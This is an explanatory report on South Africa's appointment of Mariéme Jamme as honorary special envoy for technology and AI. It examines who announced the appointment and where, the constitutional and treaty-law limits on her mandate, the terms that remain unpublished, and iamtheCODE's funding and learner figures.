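# South Africa's appointment of Mariéme Jamme as special envoy for technology and AI

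## What was announced, when and by whom

In early July 2026, South Africa's Department of Women, Youth and Persons with Disabilities announced Mariéme Jamme's appointment as the country's Special Envoy for Technology and Artificial Intelligence. Jamme founded and runs iamtheCODE, an organisation that teaches girls and women coding and digital skills. Her role is honorary and non-executive, so she has advisory and representative duties but does not run a department. South Africa had no national AI policy at the time because the government had withdrawn the draft it published in April.

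SAnews, the government's news agency, gives the fullest account of the appointment in *South Africa appoints Mariéme Jamme as AI special envoy* (2026). The headline shortens her title, which in full puts technology before AI. The duties SAnews lists extend well beyond AI and include workforce readiness, "innovation ecosystems" and partnerships with investors.

According to the article, Jamme is to act as South Africa's "global representative and adviser on technology diplomacy, responsible AI governance and ...". The department's apparent reason for the appointment is that AI has to serve people and "its future cannot be shaped by only a handful of countries or institutions". The department also linked the post to its work for women, young people and persons with disabilities, and to its ambition to bring Africa's priorities into international AI policy. However, it can appoint her to represent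 only South Africa, and nothing published suggests that other African governments were involved in choosing her.

### Envoys, ambassadors and technology diplomacy

A special envoy is appointed by a government to represent it on one subject or mission, and usually doesn't head an embassy. An ambassador holds a standing post as head of an embassy, or of a permanent mission to a body such as the United Nations, and represents the state there on all matters.

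South Africa has recently used both an ambassador and a special envoy in its relations with the United States. Its ambassador in Washington, Ebrahim Rasool, left in March 2025. The next month, Mcebisi Jonas thanked President Cyril Ramaphosa for making him special envoy to the United States (Jonas, 2025). The ambassador's post stayed vacant for about a year, until Ramaphosa chose Roelf Meyer. When Parliament reported the choice in April 2026, it called Meyer an "envoy" too (Parliament of South Africa, 2026), so official usage does not always distinguish between the two terms.

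Jamme's role covers technology and AI, whereas Jonas was responsible for dealing with a particular country. The closest parallel to her title is that of Amandeep Gill, the UN Secretary-General's special envoy for digital and emerging technologies.

Technology diplomacy, the first item in Jamme's brief, means a government's dealings with other states, international bodies and technology companies over technology and how it is regulated. *SA calls for global guardrails on artificial intelligence at UNGA81* (Molobela, 2026) gives a clear example. Mxolisi Nkosi, South Africa's ambassador to the United Nations in New York, told Molobela in September 2026 that the country would raise AI governance at that year's General Assembly and wanted a global framework for it. He pointed out that some technology companies had themselves called for slower development.

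### The parts of government involved

The Presidency is the office of South Africa's president, who is head of both state and government. In November 2026, Ramaphosa led a delegation to Silicon Valley. The visit was meant to inform the country's approach to developing and using AI, according to the South African Government's *President Cyril Ramaphosa arrives in Silicon Valley, California, United States of America* (2026). Talks at Microsoft covered data sovereignty, skills and the company's South African investments, SAnews reported in *President explores deeper AI, technology partnerships with Silicon Valley giants* (2026).

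The office of Sindisiwe Chikunga, Minister in the Presidency for Women, Youth and Persons with Disabilities, rather than the president, announced Jamme's appointment. A "Minister in the Presidency" is a cabinet minister whose portfolio sits within the Presidency, and more than one minister has the title. The Ministry in the Presidency's *Statement on the Cabinet meeting of Wednesday, 1 July 2026* (2026), for example, came from a different minister's office.

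Chikunga has led the women's department since Ramaphosa formed his current cabinet (Department of Women, Youth and Persons with Disabilities, 2024). The department describes its mandate as advancing the empowerment of women, young people and people with disabilities through "mainstreaming, advocacy, monitoring and evaluation", so much of its work consists of pressing and checking other parts of the state. In April 2026, before the appointment, Chikunga told a youth summit of the BRICS countries (a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) that AI is not neutral and that young people should help to set global standards for it, according to SAnews' *Youth challenged to shape global AI governance* (2026).

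Three other departments have a more direct claim on the envoy's subject:

- **The communications department**, formally the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies, is responsible for the national AI policy. Its minister, Solly Malatsi, appointed an independent expert panel from 1 May 2026 to support the review of the draft, as CSIR (2026), a state research council, reported. The department also conducts technology diplomacy of its own: Indiplomacy (2026) described a delegation that its deputy minister, Mondli Gungubele, led to Singapore in April for talks on AI, cybersecurity and digital skills.
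- **The foreign ministry**, formally the Department of International Relations and Cooperation, runs the embassies and missions. On AI it supplies the diplomats, such as Nkosi in New York and the High Commission staff who supported Gungubele's visit to Singapore.
- **The science department**, formally the Department of Science, Technology and Innovation, deals with research and with some of the international AI agenda. Its minister, Blade Nzimande, met Gill in April 2025 to discuss the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations framework for digital cooperation that covers AI, according to the South African Government's *Minister Blade Nzimande on meeting with the UN’s Under-Secretary and Special Envoy*.

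By subject alone, the communications department or the foreign ministry would have been a more obvious place for a technology envoy than the women's department, which controls neither the AI policy nor the embassies. The women's department's link to the role is digital inclusion, one of the three areas in Jamme's brief.

### Tianjin or Dalian

On Monday 6 July 2026, SAnews quoted a statement that the department had issued on Saturday 4 July. SAnews wrote that Chikunga's office had already announced the appointment during a recent "AMC Davos 2026" gathering in Tianjin, China.

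That description does not quite fit any known event. The nearest match is the Annual Meeting of the New Champions (AMNC), commonly called Summer Davos, which the World Economic Forum holds in China each year with an emphasis on innovation and emerging markets. The Forum also runs the winter meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland.

The 2026 Summer Davos took place in Dalian, a port city in north-eastern China. The World Economic Forum's *Global Leaders Gather in Dalian for Summer Davos to Unlock Innovation* (2026) gave the dates as 23 to 25 June and forecast more than 1,700 participants from over 90 countries. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs also gave Dalian as the location when it announced the premier's attendance in *Li Qiang to Attend the 17th Annual Meeting of the New Champions* (2026). Tianjin hosted the previous meeting from 24 to 26 June 2025, according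 to the World Economic Forum (2025). On the last day of that meeting, the organisers looked ahead to Dalian in their live blog, *Day 3 at ‘Summer Davos’ 2025* (2025).

A second South African outlet, the technology news site ITWeb, reported the appointment on 7 July in *SA appoints special envoy for AI and tech* (2026). It cited the women's department and correctly named Dalian as the host city of the 17th Annual Meeting of the New Champions, where it said the announcement was made.

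Tianjin is therefore probably an error, easily made because the meeting alternates between the two cities (China Daily, 2026). The missing letter in "AMC" also suggests that the writer was not copying from the Forum's own material. South African officials had confused the Forum's events before. In January 2026 the government had to clarify that it would host a "Special Davos Meeting" in 2027, not the Africa summit it had announced earlier, according to SAnews' *SA to host WEF Special Davos Meeting in 2027* (2026).

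It is unclear who made the mistake this time. The department may have written Tianjin and ITWeb corrected it, or the department may have written Dalian and SAnews changed it. Bizcommunity's *South Africa names Mariéme Jamme as AI special envoy* (2026) also gives Tianjin, but it uses the same wording as SAnews, so it is not independent confirmation.

Tianjin could still be correct if Chikunga's office made the announcement at the 2025 meeting, or if there was a separate event in Tianjin around the time of the 2026 meeting. However, SAnews wrote "recent" and "2026", and a year's wait before a press statement would be strange. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) covered side events on 20 and 21 June, with company visits and discussions for the Forum's network of young leaders, but these took place in Dalian. Apart from the disputed phrase, there is no sign of a Tianjin event, so one seems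 unlikely, though it has not been ruled out.

If the announcement was made in Dalian, it took place between 23 and 25 June, and the department's statement followed nine to eleven days later. The news would then have reached the South African public in July 2026. Neither SAnews nor ITWeb said when the appointment took effect.

It is also uncertain who spoke in China. SAnews credited Chikunga's office but did not say that the minister herself was at the meeting. The Department of Women, Youth and Persons with Disabilities, which she heads, expected her at a United States embassy event in Pretoria on 1 July (*Minister Chikunga to represent South African Government at the 250th Anniversary*, 2026), but that does not show where she was the previous week. Deputy President Paul Mashatile was in China from 20 to 26 June. The Cabinet's account of his trip covers a supply-chain expo and a meeting with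 China's vice president but does not mention an envoy.

The Forum's own material does little to establish where or on what day the appointment was announced. Its June release, issued a week before the meeting, named five of the more than 50 sessions it planned to livestream. None of the five concerned South Africa, but a release that early was unlikely to list one country's appointment. Jamme's long-standing ties to the Forum may explain the choice of venue. Her profile on its website, *Lady Marieme Jamme*, describes her as one of its Young Global Leaders and a founding member of its council on reskilling. In late July 2026 the profile still did not include the envoy post, though organisations often leave such pages out of date. A session listing or a recording from Dalian would settle both the place and the day, but none has surfaced.

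### One statement behind the coverage

The known reports all appear to be based on the department's statement of 4 July. SAnews and ITWeb used the same description of the role, overlapping quotations from Chikunga and Jamme, and nearly identical paragraphs about Jamme's career. Neither outlet quoted anyone else, including Malatsi's department, the foreign ministry or an outside expert.

The original statement has not been found either. This is a little surprising, because the women's department posts its statements online, including the one about the embassy event three days earlier. The SAnews and ITWeb reports match closely, so both probably reproduced the text faithfully, but the match does not further confirm the contents because both outlets relied on the same office. There is little reason to doubt that the department announced the appointment, since the government's news agency reported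 it with quotations from the minister. However, there is little evidence that the rest of the government supported it.

The Cabinet met on 1 July, after Summer Davos and three days before the department's statement. The South African Government's *Full Statement on the Cabinet meeting of 1 July 2026* (2026) lists more than thirty appointees, but Jamme is not among them. Some of the posts are minor, such as alternate members of a mine safety council, and one is international, the country's chief representative on a water commission with Lesotho. Her absence is only weak evidence against the appointment, because an honorary adviser may not need Cabinet approval and ministers could have discussed her at another meeting.

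President Ramaphosa announced Jonas's appointment himself. In *Statement by President Cyril Ramaphosa on the appointment of his Special Envoy*, he called Jonas "my Special Envoy" and "the official representative of the President and the Government", and the foreign ministry published Jonas's own statement on its website. No comparable statement about Jamme has surfaced from the Presidency or the foreign ministry.

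The post most likely began with Chikunga and the women's department. The department is the only institution that SAnews and ITWeb identified behind the decision, and Chikunga is the only office-holder whom Jamme thanked by name. SAnews wrote that "the South African government" had appointed Jamme, and Chikunga, as a member of the cabinet, can reasonably claim to act for the government. The public record does not show whether Ramaphosa or the foreign minister approved the appointment beforehand.

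## What the role allows her to do

Jamme has no known mandate from the president, so her authority depends on how the women's department described her job. The public description is two sentences in SAnews' report. Neither is in quotation marks, so some of the wording may be the news agency's own.

### The published mandate

The first sentence calls the role "honorary, strategic and non-executive". "Honorary" normally means unpaid, though it doesn't rule out expenses or an allowance. "Strategic" has no legal meaning and suggests only that she should work on broad direction, not daily administration. "Non-executive" limits her most, because it means she can recommend decisions but can't make them, instruct officials or spend the department's money. Unlike a company's non-executive directors, who vote on its board, Jamme has no known seat or vote anywhere in government.

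The same sentence describes her as South Africa's "global representative and adviser". As a representative she can appear under the country's name, and "global" means that she isn't confined to one country or organisation. Unlike an ambassador, though, she has no host government that has formally accepted her posting, so a foreign ministry or UN body would have to decide whether to treat her as a delegate, a guest or a campaigner. It is also unclear whether she advises Chikunga, the whole Cabinet, the president, or Malatsi, the communications minister.

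The second sentence lists her duties, but the two main reports word it differently. SAnews reported that she will be "supporting South Africa's engagement" with governments, international bodies, academics, investors and industry, which means working alongside the officials who conduct it. ITWeb wrote that she will be "engaging with" them, which could mean conducting that engagement herself. SAnews' version is probably closer to the department's text, because ITWeb shortened the passage in other ways too.

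| Duty | What it permits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Technology diplomacy | Meeting foreign officials and technology companies, and making introductions | Whether she may deliver official messages |
| Responsible AI governance | Advising on AI rules and arguing for them abroad | Whose position she argues while the country has no AI policy |
| Digital inclusion | Promoting access to technology for women, young people and persons with disabilities | Whether she has a say in the programmes that provide it |
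| Workforce readiness | Promoting training in digital and AI skills | Whether she may help to choose who does the training |
| Innovation ecosystems (networks of start-ups, universities and investors) | Bringing South African firms and foreign investors together | How she decides which firms to introduce |
| Strategic partnerships | Finding partners and opening discussions | Who negotiates the terms and who signs |

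Her position is strongest on digital inclusion, which falls within Chikunga's own portfolio. For most of her other duties, she would need help from ministers who have said nothing publicly about her. Neither report mentions any power to negotiate, sign agreements or spend money. By contrast, the Presidency said that Jonas, the envoy to the United States, would "lead negotiations".

### Who may appoint a representative abroad

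Section 84(2)(i) of the Constitution makes the president responsible for "appointing ambassadors, plenipotentiaries, and diplomatic and consular representatives", according to the text in the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *The president and national executive*. A plenipotentiary is a person with full authority to act for a state. The foreign ministry (DIRCO) reads the clause as a personal power of the president. It explained in one official reply that appointing heads of mission is the president's "sole prerogative" because they represent the head of state. In another, it noted that the Constitution sets no criteria for choosing them.

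The chapter doesn't define "diplomatic representative", which leaves unclear whether a minister's honorary envoy counts as one. The closest guide is the Government Gazette's *Foreign Service Act, 2019* (2020), which governs South Africa's diplomats and took effect on 25 August 2022, according to the South African Government's *Foreign Service Act 26 of 2019*. The Act's definition of "Head of Mission" covers ambassadors, high commissioners, consuls-general and permanent representatives, as well as "any other person appointed to represent the Republic as such" under section 84(2)(i).

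That last category looks wide enough to include an envoy, but the definition also requires recognition under the international conventions on diplomats, consuls and the United Nations. Those conventions deal mainly with people who hold a post that another state or an international body has accepted. The Act similarly limits the Foreign Service to people who serve in a South African mission and are accredited to a foreign state. Jamme has no known mission post or accreditation, so she is very unlikely to be a member of the Foreign Service.

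The Act reserves membership of the service for citizens and provides for compulsory training and a security clearance. These rules don't apply to someone outside the service, so her nationality doesn't disqualify her from an honorary role. But being outside the service also means she lacks a diplomat's standing. The Act makes DIRCO responsible for conducting "all diplomatic communications" with foreign states and international organisations, with no exception for envoys chosen by other ministers.

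DIRCO lists special envoys among the people whom South Africa's Diplomatic Immunities and Privileges Act covers. But the Act, as DIRCO summarises it, concerns immunities and privileges, so it doesn't establish who may appoint the country's own envoys.

Jamme seems to be an honorary adviser who also speaks for South Africa at events, since her role is described as "honorary" and "non-executive" and she has no accreditation. On that reading, section 84 of the constitution doesn't apply. If "global representative" instead makes her a diplomatic representative in the constitutional sense, section 84 required the president to appoint her. Section 101 requires a presidential decision to be in writing if it has legal consequences, and no such document about her is public.

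The title appears to give Jamme no legal authority of her own. Neither the Constitution's chapter on the executive nor the Foreign Service Act mentions a minister's honorary envoy, but neither text forbids a minister to ask a private person for advice or advocacy. They don't establish that the appointment was irregular, and no known source calls it that. Chikunga remains answerable for the arrangement because section 92 of the Constitution requires ministers to give Parliament "full and regular reports concerning matters under their control".

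### Full powers

International law has its own rules on who can commit a state. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties uses the term "full powers" for a document in which a state names a person to represent it in negotiating a treaty, adopting or authenticating its text, or expressing the state's consent to be bound.

Under Article 7, a person can represent a state for adopting or authenticating a treaty text, or for consenting to it, in one of two ways. The person either produces full powers or relies on the practice of the states concerned, or on other circumstances, to show that they meant to do without the document. Some office-holders need no document because of the jobs they do. Wikisource's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) lists them:

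- Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can perform every act needed to conclude a treaty.
- Heads of diplomatic missions can adopt the text of a treaty with the country that hosts them.
- Representatives whom a state has accredited to a conference or an international organisation can adopt a text there.

Neither a special envoy nor a minister for women, youth and persons with disabilities is on the list. Chikunga would herself need full powers to sign a treaty, so she couldn't pass on that authority simply by naming an envoy. The *Model Instrument of Full Powers* has a space for the signature of a head of state, head of government or foreign minister. It also has spaces for the treaty's title and the act the holder may perform, so it authorises a specific task.

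If someone without authority signs anyway, the signature has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. This rule is in Article 8 of a companion convention of 1986, and the 1969 convention has the same rule for states. DIRCO's *FAQS* define an "instrument of full power" in nearly the same terms, and separately define "credentials" as the papers a delegate needs to negotiate a multilateral treaty at a conference.

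### Four cases

The published mandate allows Jamme to speak on a conference panel about AI without formal approval beyond whatever Chikunga's office asks for. She can describe South Africa's published positions and argue for digital inclusion, but she can't announce a new policy, because section 85 of the Constitution gives the president and the Cabinet the power to make national policy. South Africa still had no national AI policy on 17 November 2026, as van Rooyen (2026) pointed out in *Ramaphosa's AI investment pitch in Silicon Valley*, so she could be strongly tempted to fill the gap. A careful speaker would say which remarks were the government's and which were her own.

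Negotiating a UN text would be harder for Jamme. In September 2026 South Africa wanted the General Assembly to issue a statement committing governments to develop a framework for AI (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africa Seeks UN Commitment to Global AI Governance Framework*). Such a statement normally creates no treaty obligations, so nobody needs full powers to work on it. But DIRCO and its mission in New York are still responsible for the work, and the head of the mission must follow the instructions of DIRCO's director-general. Jamme could help with drafting or lobbying if DIRCO included her in the delegation. Her mandate to "support" engagement allows this but doesn't entitle her to a place in the delegation.

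If the text were a treaty, she would need credentials to take part as a delegate and full powers to sign. Section 231 of the Constitution makes the national executive responsible for negotiating and signing all international agreements (acts.co.za, *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996*, 1996). *International Relations*, a chapter in the official guide to the country by the government communication service (GCIS), describes negotiating and signing them as the president's prerogative.

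Under DIRCO's *Procedure for concluding international agreements*, the responsible department first obtains one legal opinion on domestic law and another on international law. DIRCO's lawyers then certify the text. The department's minister countersigns a President's Minute, the document that records the president's approval. No one can sign the agreement until the president has signed the minute. If the agreement needs ratification, both houses of Parliament must also approve it, and DIRCO's *Ratification/accession procedure* tells departments to allow at least eight weeks for that.

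Jamme's authority to sign agreements is most likely to come up over a memorandum with a technology company. Ramaphosa wanted practical AI initiatives within 90 days of his November trip to Silicon Valley, van Rooyen reported, and memoranda are a common way to start them. A company is not a state, so a memorandum with one isn't a treaty and the rules on full powers don't apply. Jamme would still need authority to sign for a South African department, and nothing in the mandate gives her that. She can find the partner and help shape the proposal, but an official who can commit the department should sign, ordinarily its director-general or a person with delegated authority. If the project dealt with AI policy or infrastructure, the communications department would need to agree too.

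The document could still be binding even if it were called a memorandum or a declaration of intent. DIRCO advises that the content of an agreement between states, not its title, decides whether it binds them, and the same caution makes sense with companies. Jamme can sign for iamtheCODE, but a company may believe it has an agreement with South Africa when it has one with her organisation, so any such document should name the party she is signing for.

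The treaty rules would apply to a similar memorandum with a foreign government's ministry if its terms were binding. According to DIRCO, South Africa doesn't conclude international agreements between ministries, so the women's department couldn't make one in its own name.

In the last case, Jamme promises public money, perhaps a contribution to a training fund that a foreign partner has offered to match. Her mandate clearly doesn't allow this, because a non-executive role carries no power to spend. If the women's department already had suitable funds in its budget, its director-general, who is responsible for its spending, would have to approve the commitment. If it didn't, new money would have to be allocated through the government's budget process and Parliament. And if the promise formed part of an international agreement that required extra budget, Parliament would have to approve the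 agreement itself. Until the required approvals were given, she could only say that she would recommend the contribution.

### The terms that remain unpublished

A member of Parliament once asked the finance minister about a person newly appointed to his office. The MP wanted the job description, performance targets, date of appointment, selection process and pay, as the National Assembly's *Question for Written Reply* records. The job description was among the details the minister supplied. For Jamme, the public has only a general list of duties. The following documents and terms may exist inside the department, but none has surfaced:

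- A letter of appointment would establish who appointed her, on what date and under what power. It could also replace the general duties with specific ones. Such letters do become public: in one to Deputy Minister Botes, the foreign minister explained that deputy ministers needed specific responsibilities "so that there is clarity" about their role, and DIRCO's copy is on the government's website.
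- The length of her term would show when someone has to decide whether to renew the appointment. It might also settle whether she stays on if Chikunga leaves the ministry.
- A reporting line would identify the person who instructs her, receives her advice and corrects her if she contradicts another department. Jonas said that news of his work would come through the Presidency and DIRCO, according to SAnews' *Jonas pledges to do his best to strengthen US-SA ties*.
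- A budget would reveal whether she can commission research or hold meetings of her own, or has to ask the department each time.
- Staffing details would make clear who prepares her briefings and follows up her meetings. If iamtheCODE's employees do it, a private organisation is subsidising a public role and may learn the government's plans early.
- Rules on travel costs would identify who pays for her flights and hotels, which matters most if the payer is a company that wants something from the government. They should also cover allowances, since an envoy outside the regular payroll may still receive money. Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs (2021) disclosed that it had paid five retired staff €10,000 each for two years as special envoys in a UN Security Council campaign, while a sixth waived the payment.
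- Conflict-of-interest rules would determine what she must declare and when she must step aside, for instance if a partner of iamtheCODE sought a government contract.

The last gap is the most serious, because the rules for other public representatives don't clearly apply to her. Section 96 of the Constitution bars ministers and deputy ministers from other paid work and from situations that risk a conflict with their private interests. The Foreign Service Act makes it a crime for a member of the service to exploit that position by using state resources for personal financial gain. Jamme is not a minister and, on the available evidence, not a member of the service. General laws against corruption still apply to her, but they punish misconduct after the fact and don't replace a declaration of interests at the start. Jonas's chairmanship of the telecoms group MTN has already led the Democratic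 Alliance, a political party, to question in a statement whether his business interests clashed with his mandate (DA, 2025).

### The case for a light role and the case against it

The best argument for an arrangement like this is speed. An honorary envoy can start work without a host government's consent or a place in an embassy. Jamme can attend a meeting at short notice if she is invited and someone pays for her travel. The role should also cost little, and the government can end it more easily than it could close a mission.

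The role also lets Jamme use her contacts among investors and the people who run international forums, which an official new to the women's department would need years to build. She can introduce a South African training college to a company with money to spend without needing permission to negotiate. The government has credited light roles with results before. The Presidency's *President Cyril Ramaphosa appoints additional special envoys on SA investments* (2019) called the country's investment envoys "instrumental" in mobilising investment. However, this was the Presidency's assessment of its own appointees, and it doesn't show how much of the money would have come anyway.

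But contacts abroad can't easily tell how much authority her statements have. A company that Jamme encourages may later hear something different from Malatsi's department, and a foreign diplomat may decide it's safer to call the embassy. The Presidency addressed this problem for Jonas by stating that his outreach did not "in any way supersede" the leading role of the trade department and DIRCO, as quoted in Jacaranda FM's *Presidency slams DA for "harassment" of Special Envoy Mcebisi Jonas*. No comparable statement about Jamme is known.

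Accountability is also weak. Parliament can question Chikunga, but the minister may know little about what a part-time envoy said at a private meeting abroad. Foreign minister Ronald Lamola told Parliament in 2025 that the "sensitive and confidential work of the Special Envoys is never publicised", according to BusinessTech's *South Africa shoots itself in both feet* (2025). The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, had argued years earlier in *Khampepe revisited* that South Africa should publish its envoys' reports, as the United Nations almost always does. Secrecy is easier to defend for a trade dispute or a peace mission than for a role that is largely public advocacy and partnership-building.

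The role has advantages for introductions, speeches and informal advice, where a mistake is embarrassing but doesn't commit the state to anything. These advantages shrink when another party wants a promise, because Jamme then has to bring in someone with authority, and the delay may cancel out the time saved. Most of the drawbacks would be easy to fix. A short public letter could name her supervisor, set an end date, require a declaration of interests and state that she can't sign agreements or spend money for the government. She would still be free to start work at once.

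## Jamme's record and its bearing on the job

Mariéme Jamme entered the technology industry without formal qualifications. She was born in Senegal in 1974, according to The Gleaner's *‘When you have skills, you become free’* (2025), and has described a childhood without schooling and an escape from sexual exploitation in France, where she was taken at 13. She later moved to England and worked as a cleaner and in bars and hotels. In an interview for the World Economic Forum's *This tech activist is on a mission to teach 1 million girls*, she recalled teaching herself to code at the public library in Guildford, south-west of London. She began with HTML, the markup language behind web pages, because she was writing a blog. Within two years she had learned seven coding languages and was ringing companies and offering to sell software.

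Her later career combined business, campaigning and board seats. She founded Africa Gathering, a forum for African leaders, and Accur8Africa, which campaigned for better data on the continent's development, according to Meaningful Business' *Mariéme Jamme*. The World Economic Forum made her a Young Global Leader in 2013. She joined the board of the World Wide Web Foundation, founded by the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee. In 2017 she won the innovation award at the Global Goals Awards, named after the United Nations' development goals for 2030.

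Jamme has said iamtheCODE was founded in 2016, though the organisation's recent press releases give 2015. Most of this account comes from interviews with her or from short biographies on other organisations' websites. Organisations usually base such biographies on text from the person described. The board seats and the award would be easy to confirm, but her consultancy work is much harder to check because none of the biographies names a client.

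*Lady Mariéme Jamme*, a biography from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), describes her as a Senegalese-born, French-British businesswoman, and The Gleaner reported in October 2025 that she lives in the United Kingdom. No known source shows that she is a South African citizen or lives in South Africa. None of this disqualifies her from an honorary role. Living abroad could help with meetings in Europe, but it probably makes her rely more on officials in Pretoria for briefings on domestic arguments about AI.

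### How iamtheCODE works

iamtheCODE works mainly in poor communities and refugee camps, and it teaches in several ways. Its digital clubs give learners a safe place to meet and use technology. At its hackathons, teams spend a day or two designing an app or other product that addresses one of the UN's development goals. Separate wellbeing clubs offer peer support. Volunteers, some from companies such as Salesforce, mentor learners over a 12-week programme, which Jamme described in 2022 as 70% technical, with the rest covering leadership and life skills.

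The online platform offers about 65,000 free courses in 19 languages. Many probably come from partners, since iamtheCODE launched the platform with the training company Skillsoft, and its Jamaican programme includes Coursera courses. The size of the catalogue is therefore a poor measure of how much teaching iamtheCODE does itself.

Local partners do much of the work in new countries. When iamtheCODE (2025) launched in Jamaica, its 89th country, two Jamaican business leaders co-founded the chapter and a registered local charity agreed to help deliver the courses. This helps explain how such a small organisation can operate in so many countries.

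The parent body has been a registered charity in England and Wales since 2020. *IAMTHECODE FOUNDATION*, a compilation of its register entry and filed accounts, shows income of £268,212 and spending of £232,110 in the year to May 2025. That spending would average about £2,600 per country across 89 countries. The largest expenses were travel and subsistence (£87,641) and consultants (£67,649). The accounts leave out the value of volunteers' time, so they understate the resources behind the programmes.

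The charity's named funders include the Mastercard Foundation, UN Women, the UN refugee agency, the accounting firm PwC and private donors. Its income fell by more than a quarter from £375,114 the previous year, but it still had reserves of £658,619, enough for nearly three years at its current rate of spending. The Jamaican press release's claim that the whole movement was "fully funded through 2030" therefore looks too strong. Jamme told The Gleaner the same week that the platform was fully funded but that money still had to be raised for laptops, food and teachers' transport.

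The trustees' largest worry in the 2025 accounts is how much depends on Jamme, who handles strategy, fundraising and operations. Her work as envoy could add to that problem, but in February iamtheCODE (2026) announced a chief operating officer, Davis Adieno, whose appointment should leave her more time for other work.

### Counting the learners

The organisation wants one million women and girls to become coders by 2030. Its progress is hard to measure because the published totals differ widely and don't all count the same thing. The Benchmark, a Nigerian outlet, reported over 80,000 learners in 80 countries. The iamtheCODE Foundation's *Annual Reports and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31st May 2024* (2024) gave more than 150,000. In September 2025, iamtheCODE (2025) published two totals in the same sentence, one for "learners" and a much larger one for "lives".

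| Source and date | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts to May 2023 | Over 50,000 | Young women and girls "trained and exposed" |
| The Benchmark, undated | Over 80,000 | Learners reached |
| Accounts to May 2024 | Over 150,000 | Young women and girls "trained and exposed" |
| World Economic Forum profile, undated | Over 400,000 | Girls trained |
| iamtheCODE, September 2025 | 150,000 | Learners reached |
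| iamtheCODE, September 2025 | Over 550,000 | Lives transformed |
| Accounts to May 2025 | Over 550,000 | Learners "trained and exposed" |

The newest filed accounts, which an independent examiner signed in March 2026, give 550,000 learners, but 150,000 is the safer figure. The higher figure would mean that the number of learners almost quadrupled in a year, which is unlikely. Four months after that financial year ended, the organisation was still reporting 150,000 learners and using 550,000 for a broader group, perhaps including relatives or other people in the community. The charity's iamtheCODE homepage also gives 150,000. The accounts probably called everyone in the broader group "learners".

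Even 150,000 can't be taken as the number of trained coders, because "trained and exposed" could cover a girl who finished a 12-week course or one who attended a single online talk. The accounts don't separate the two, and it's unclear from them whether someone who joins a club and later uses the platform is counted twice.

The events alone can't account for the totals. iamtheCODE's *Uganda Tour April 2024* (2024) described a workshop for just over 50 women and girls, and a hackathon in Johannesburg had 102 participants. The charity had held more than 900 events and virtual meetings by May 2025. At 100 people each, these would have reached about 90,000 people, so a large share of the learners must have come through the platform or much bigger online meetings.

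The foundation's spending supports the same conclusion. *Financial history IAMTHECODE FOUNDATION*, from the Charity Commission for England and Wales, shows total spending of about £827,000 over the five years to May 2025. That is roughly £5.50 per learner if there were 150,000 learners, or £1.50 if there were 550,000. That could pay for access to an existing online library, especially if a partner donates the courses, but not for weeks of in-person teaching. The calculation is rough because some learners joined before 2020 and partners bear costs of their own.

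If iamtheCODE has reached 80,000 people so far, it would need to add 230,000 a year for four years to reach its goal of one million. Starting from 150,000, it would need to add 212,500 a year, and from 550,000 it would need 112,500. The starting figure of 150,000 is the most realistic, and it means adding more people each year than the organisation reached in its first decade. The Jamaican launch plan is similarly ambitious, with support for 150,000 learners a year in the Caribbean programme alone.

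Jamme has also set a stricter standard than exposure to coding. She told the World Economic Forum that the million should learn "proper coding - not copying, pasting, but really coding well". No published total shows how many have reached that level. The best available evidence of completed work is a pilot at a high school in the Philippines, where students finished 14,805 courses, according to the iamtheCODE homepage. That figure counts courses rather than students, and one student may have finished dozens.

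Free courses and a mentor could still matter a great deal to a girl in a refugee camp, even if she never becomes a programmer. But a South African official who wanted to copy the model would need to know how many learners finish and what they do afterwards, and the headline totals don't show either.

### Work in South Africa

Jamme's public work in South Africa goes back at least to 2017, when she spoke at a Johannesburg summit organised by BCX, a South African technology company. According to ITWeb Africa's *iamtheCODE founder set on training a million female coders by 2030*, she asked businesses to support her goal of training one million coders and argued that women and girls must be part of how AI shapes the design of new products. In 2021, Basetsana Kumalo, a South African businesswoman and former Miss South Africa, joined iamtheCODE's board of advisers (iamtheCODE, 2021).

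The best-documented project is the Johannesburg hackathon of 24 and 25 March 2023, which iamtheCODE ran with UN Women's regional office. The 102 participants were high-school girls from townships in Gauteng, Johannesburg's province. They spent the first day learning about the UN's development goals and assembling coding kits with teachers from local schools. On the second day they practised coding and presented ideas for apps to a panel of judges, according to UN Women's *Bridging the gender digital divide* (2023). The article, published just after the event, doesn't cover whether any team built its app or the girls kept coding.

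The charity also mentions digital clubs in South Africa in its accounts, but doesn't give their number or location. Its link with BCX has continued. ITWeb ran a story headlined "BCX CEO to join iamtheCODE as board advisor". Jamme therefore had South African contacts in business and the UN system well before her appointment. However, there is no published total of South African learners, and the known projects are small for a country of more than 60 million people.

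### Skills, forums and AI governance

Jamme's record best fits the training part of her brief. She has spent about a decade persuading companies, UN agencies and governments to support digital education for girls, which is close to the work on digital inclusion and workforce readiness that the women's department wants from her. Her record is weaker in that it lacks evidence of results, and an adviser on training should be able to show which methods work.

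She also has international contacts who could help her in the job. Besides her role on the World Economic Forum's reskilling council, she sits on an ITU advisory board concerned with young people. Her partnership with Skillsoft came about through such a contact. She met the company's chief executive through the Forum, and they then agreed to launch the learning platform together.

There is less evidence of her work on AI governance, the rules and institutions that control how people develop and use AI. Her World Economic Forum profile says she founded Accur8Global to advise governments on AI ethics, risks and governance. The Benchmark describes it more broadly, as a consultancy on ethical data and digital practices. Neither names a government that the company has advised. SAnews said she had advised governments and other bodies on technology policy for more than two decades, but it also gave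 no examples.

Her work on data is also relevant, because governments need good data to judge how AI systems affect their citizens. Accur8Africa dealt with the quality of official statistics, and she has sat on the advisory board of Data-Pop Alliance, a coalition that promotes the use of large datasets for public benefit. More recently, iamtheCODE announced a partnership with Equity Group Foundation on AI literacy across Africa, though teaching people to use AI is different from deciding how to regulate it.

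No research paper by Jamme on AI governance has surfaced, and neither has any record of her testifying to a parliament or sitting on an official AI advisory body. She may know more than the public record shows, since confidential consultancy wouldn't appear in it. Still, other candidates would have had clearer credentials. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology and now iamtheCODE's chairman, joined the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI in 2023, according to his iamtheCODE biography. Within South Africa, ITWeb has reported that Professor Vukosi Marivate would serve on a global AI panel.

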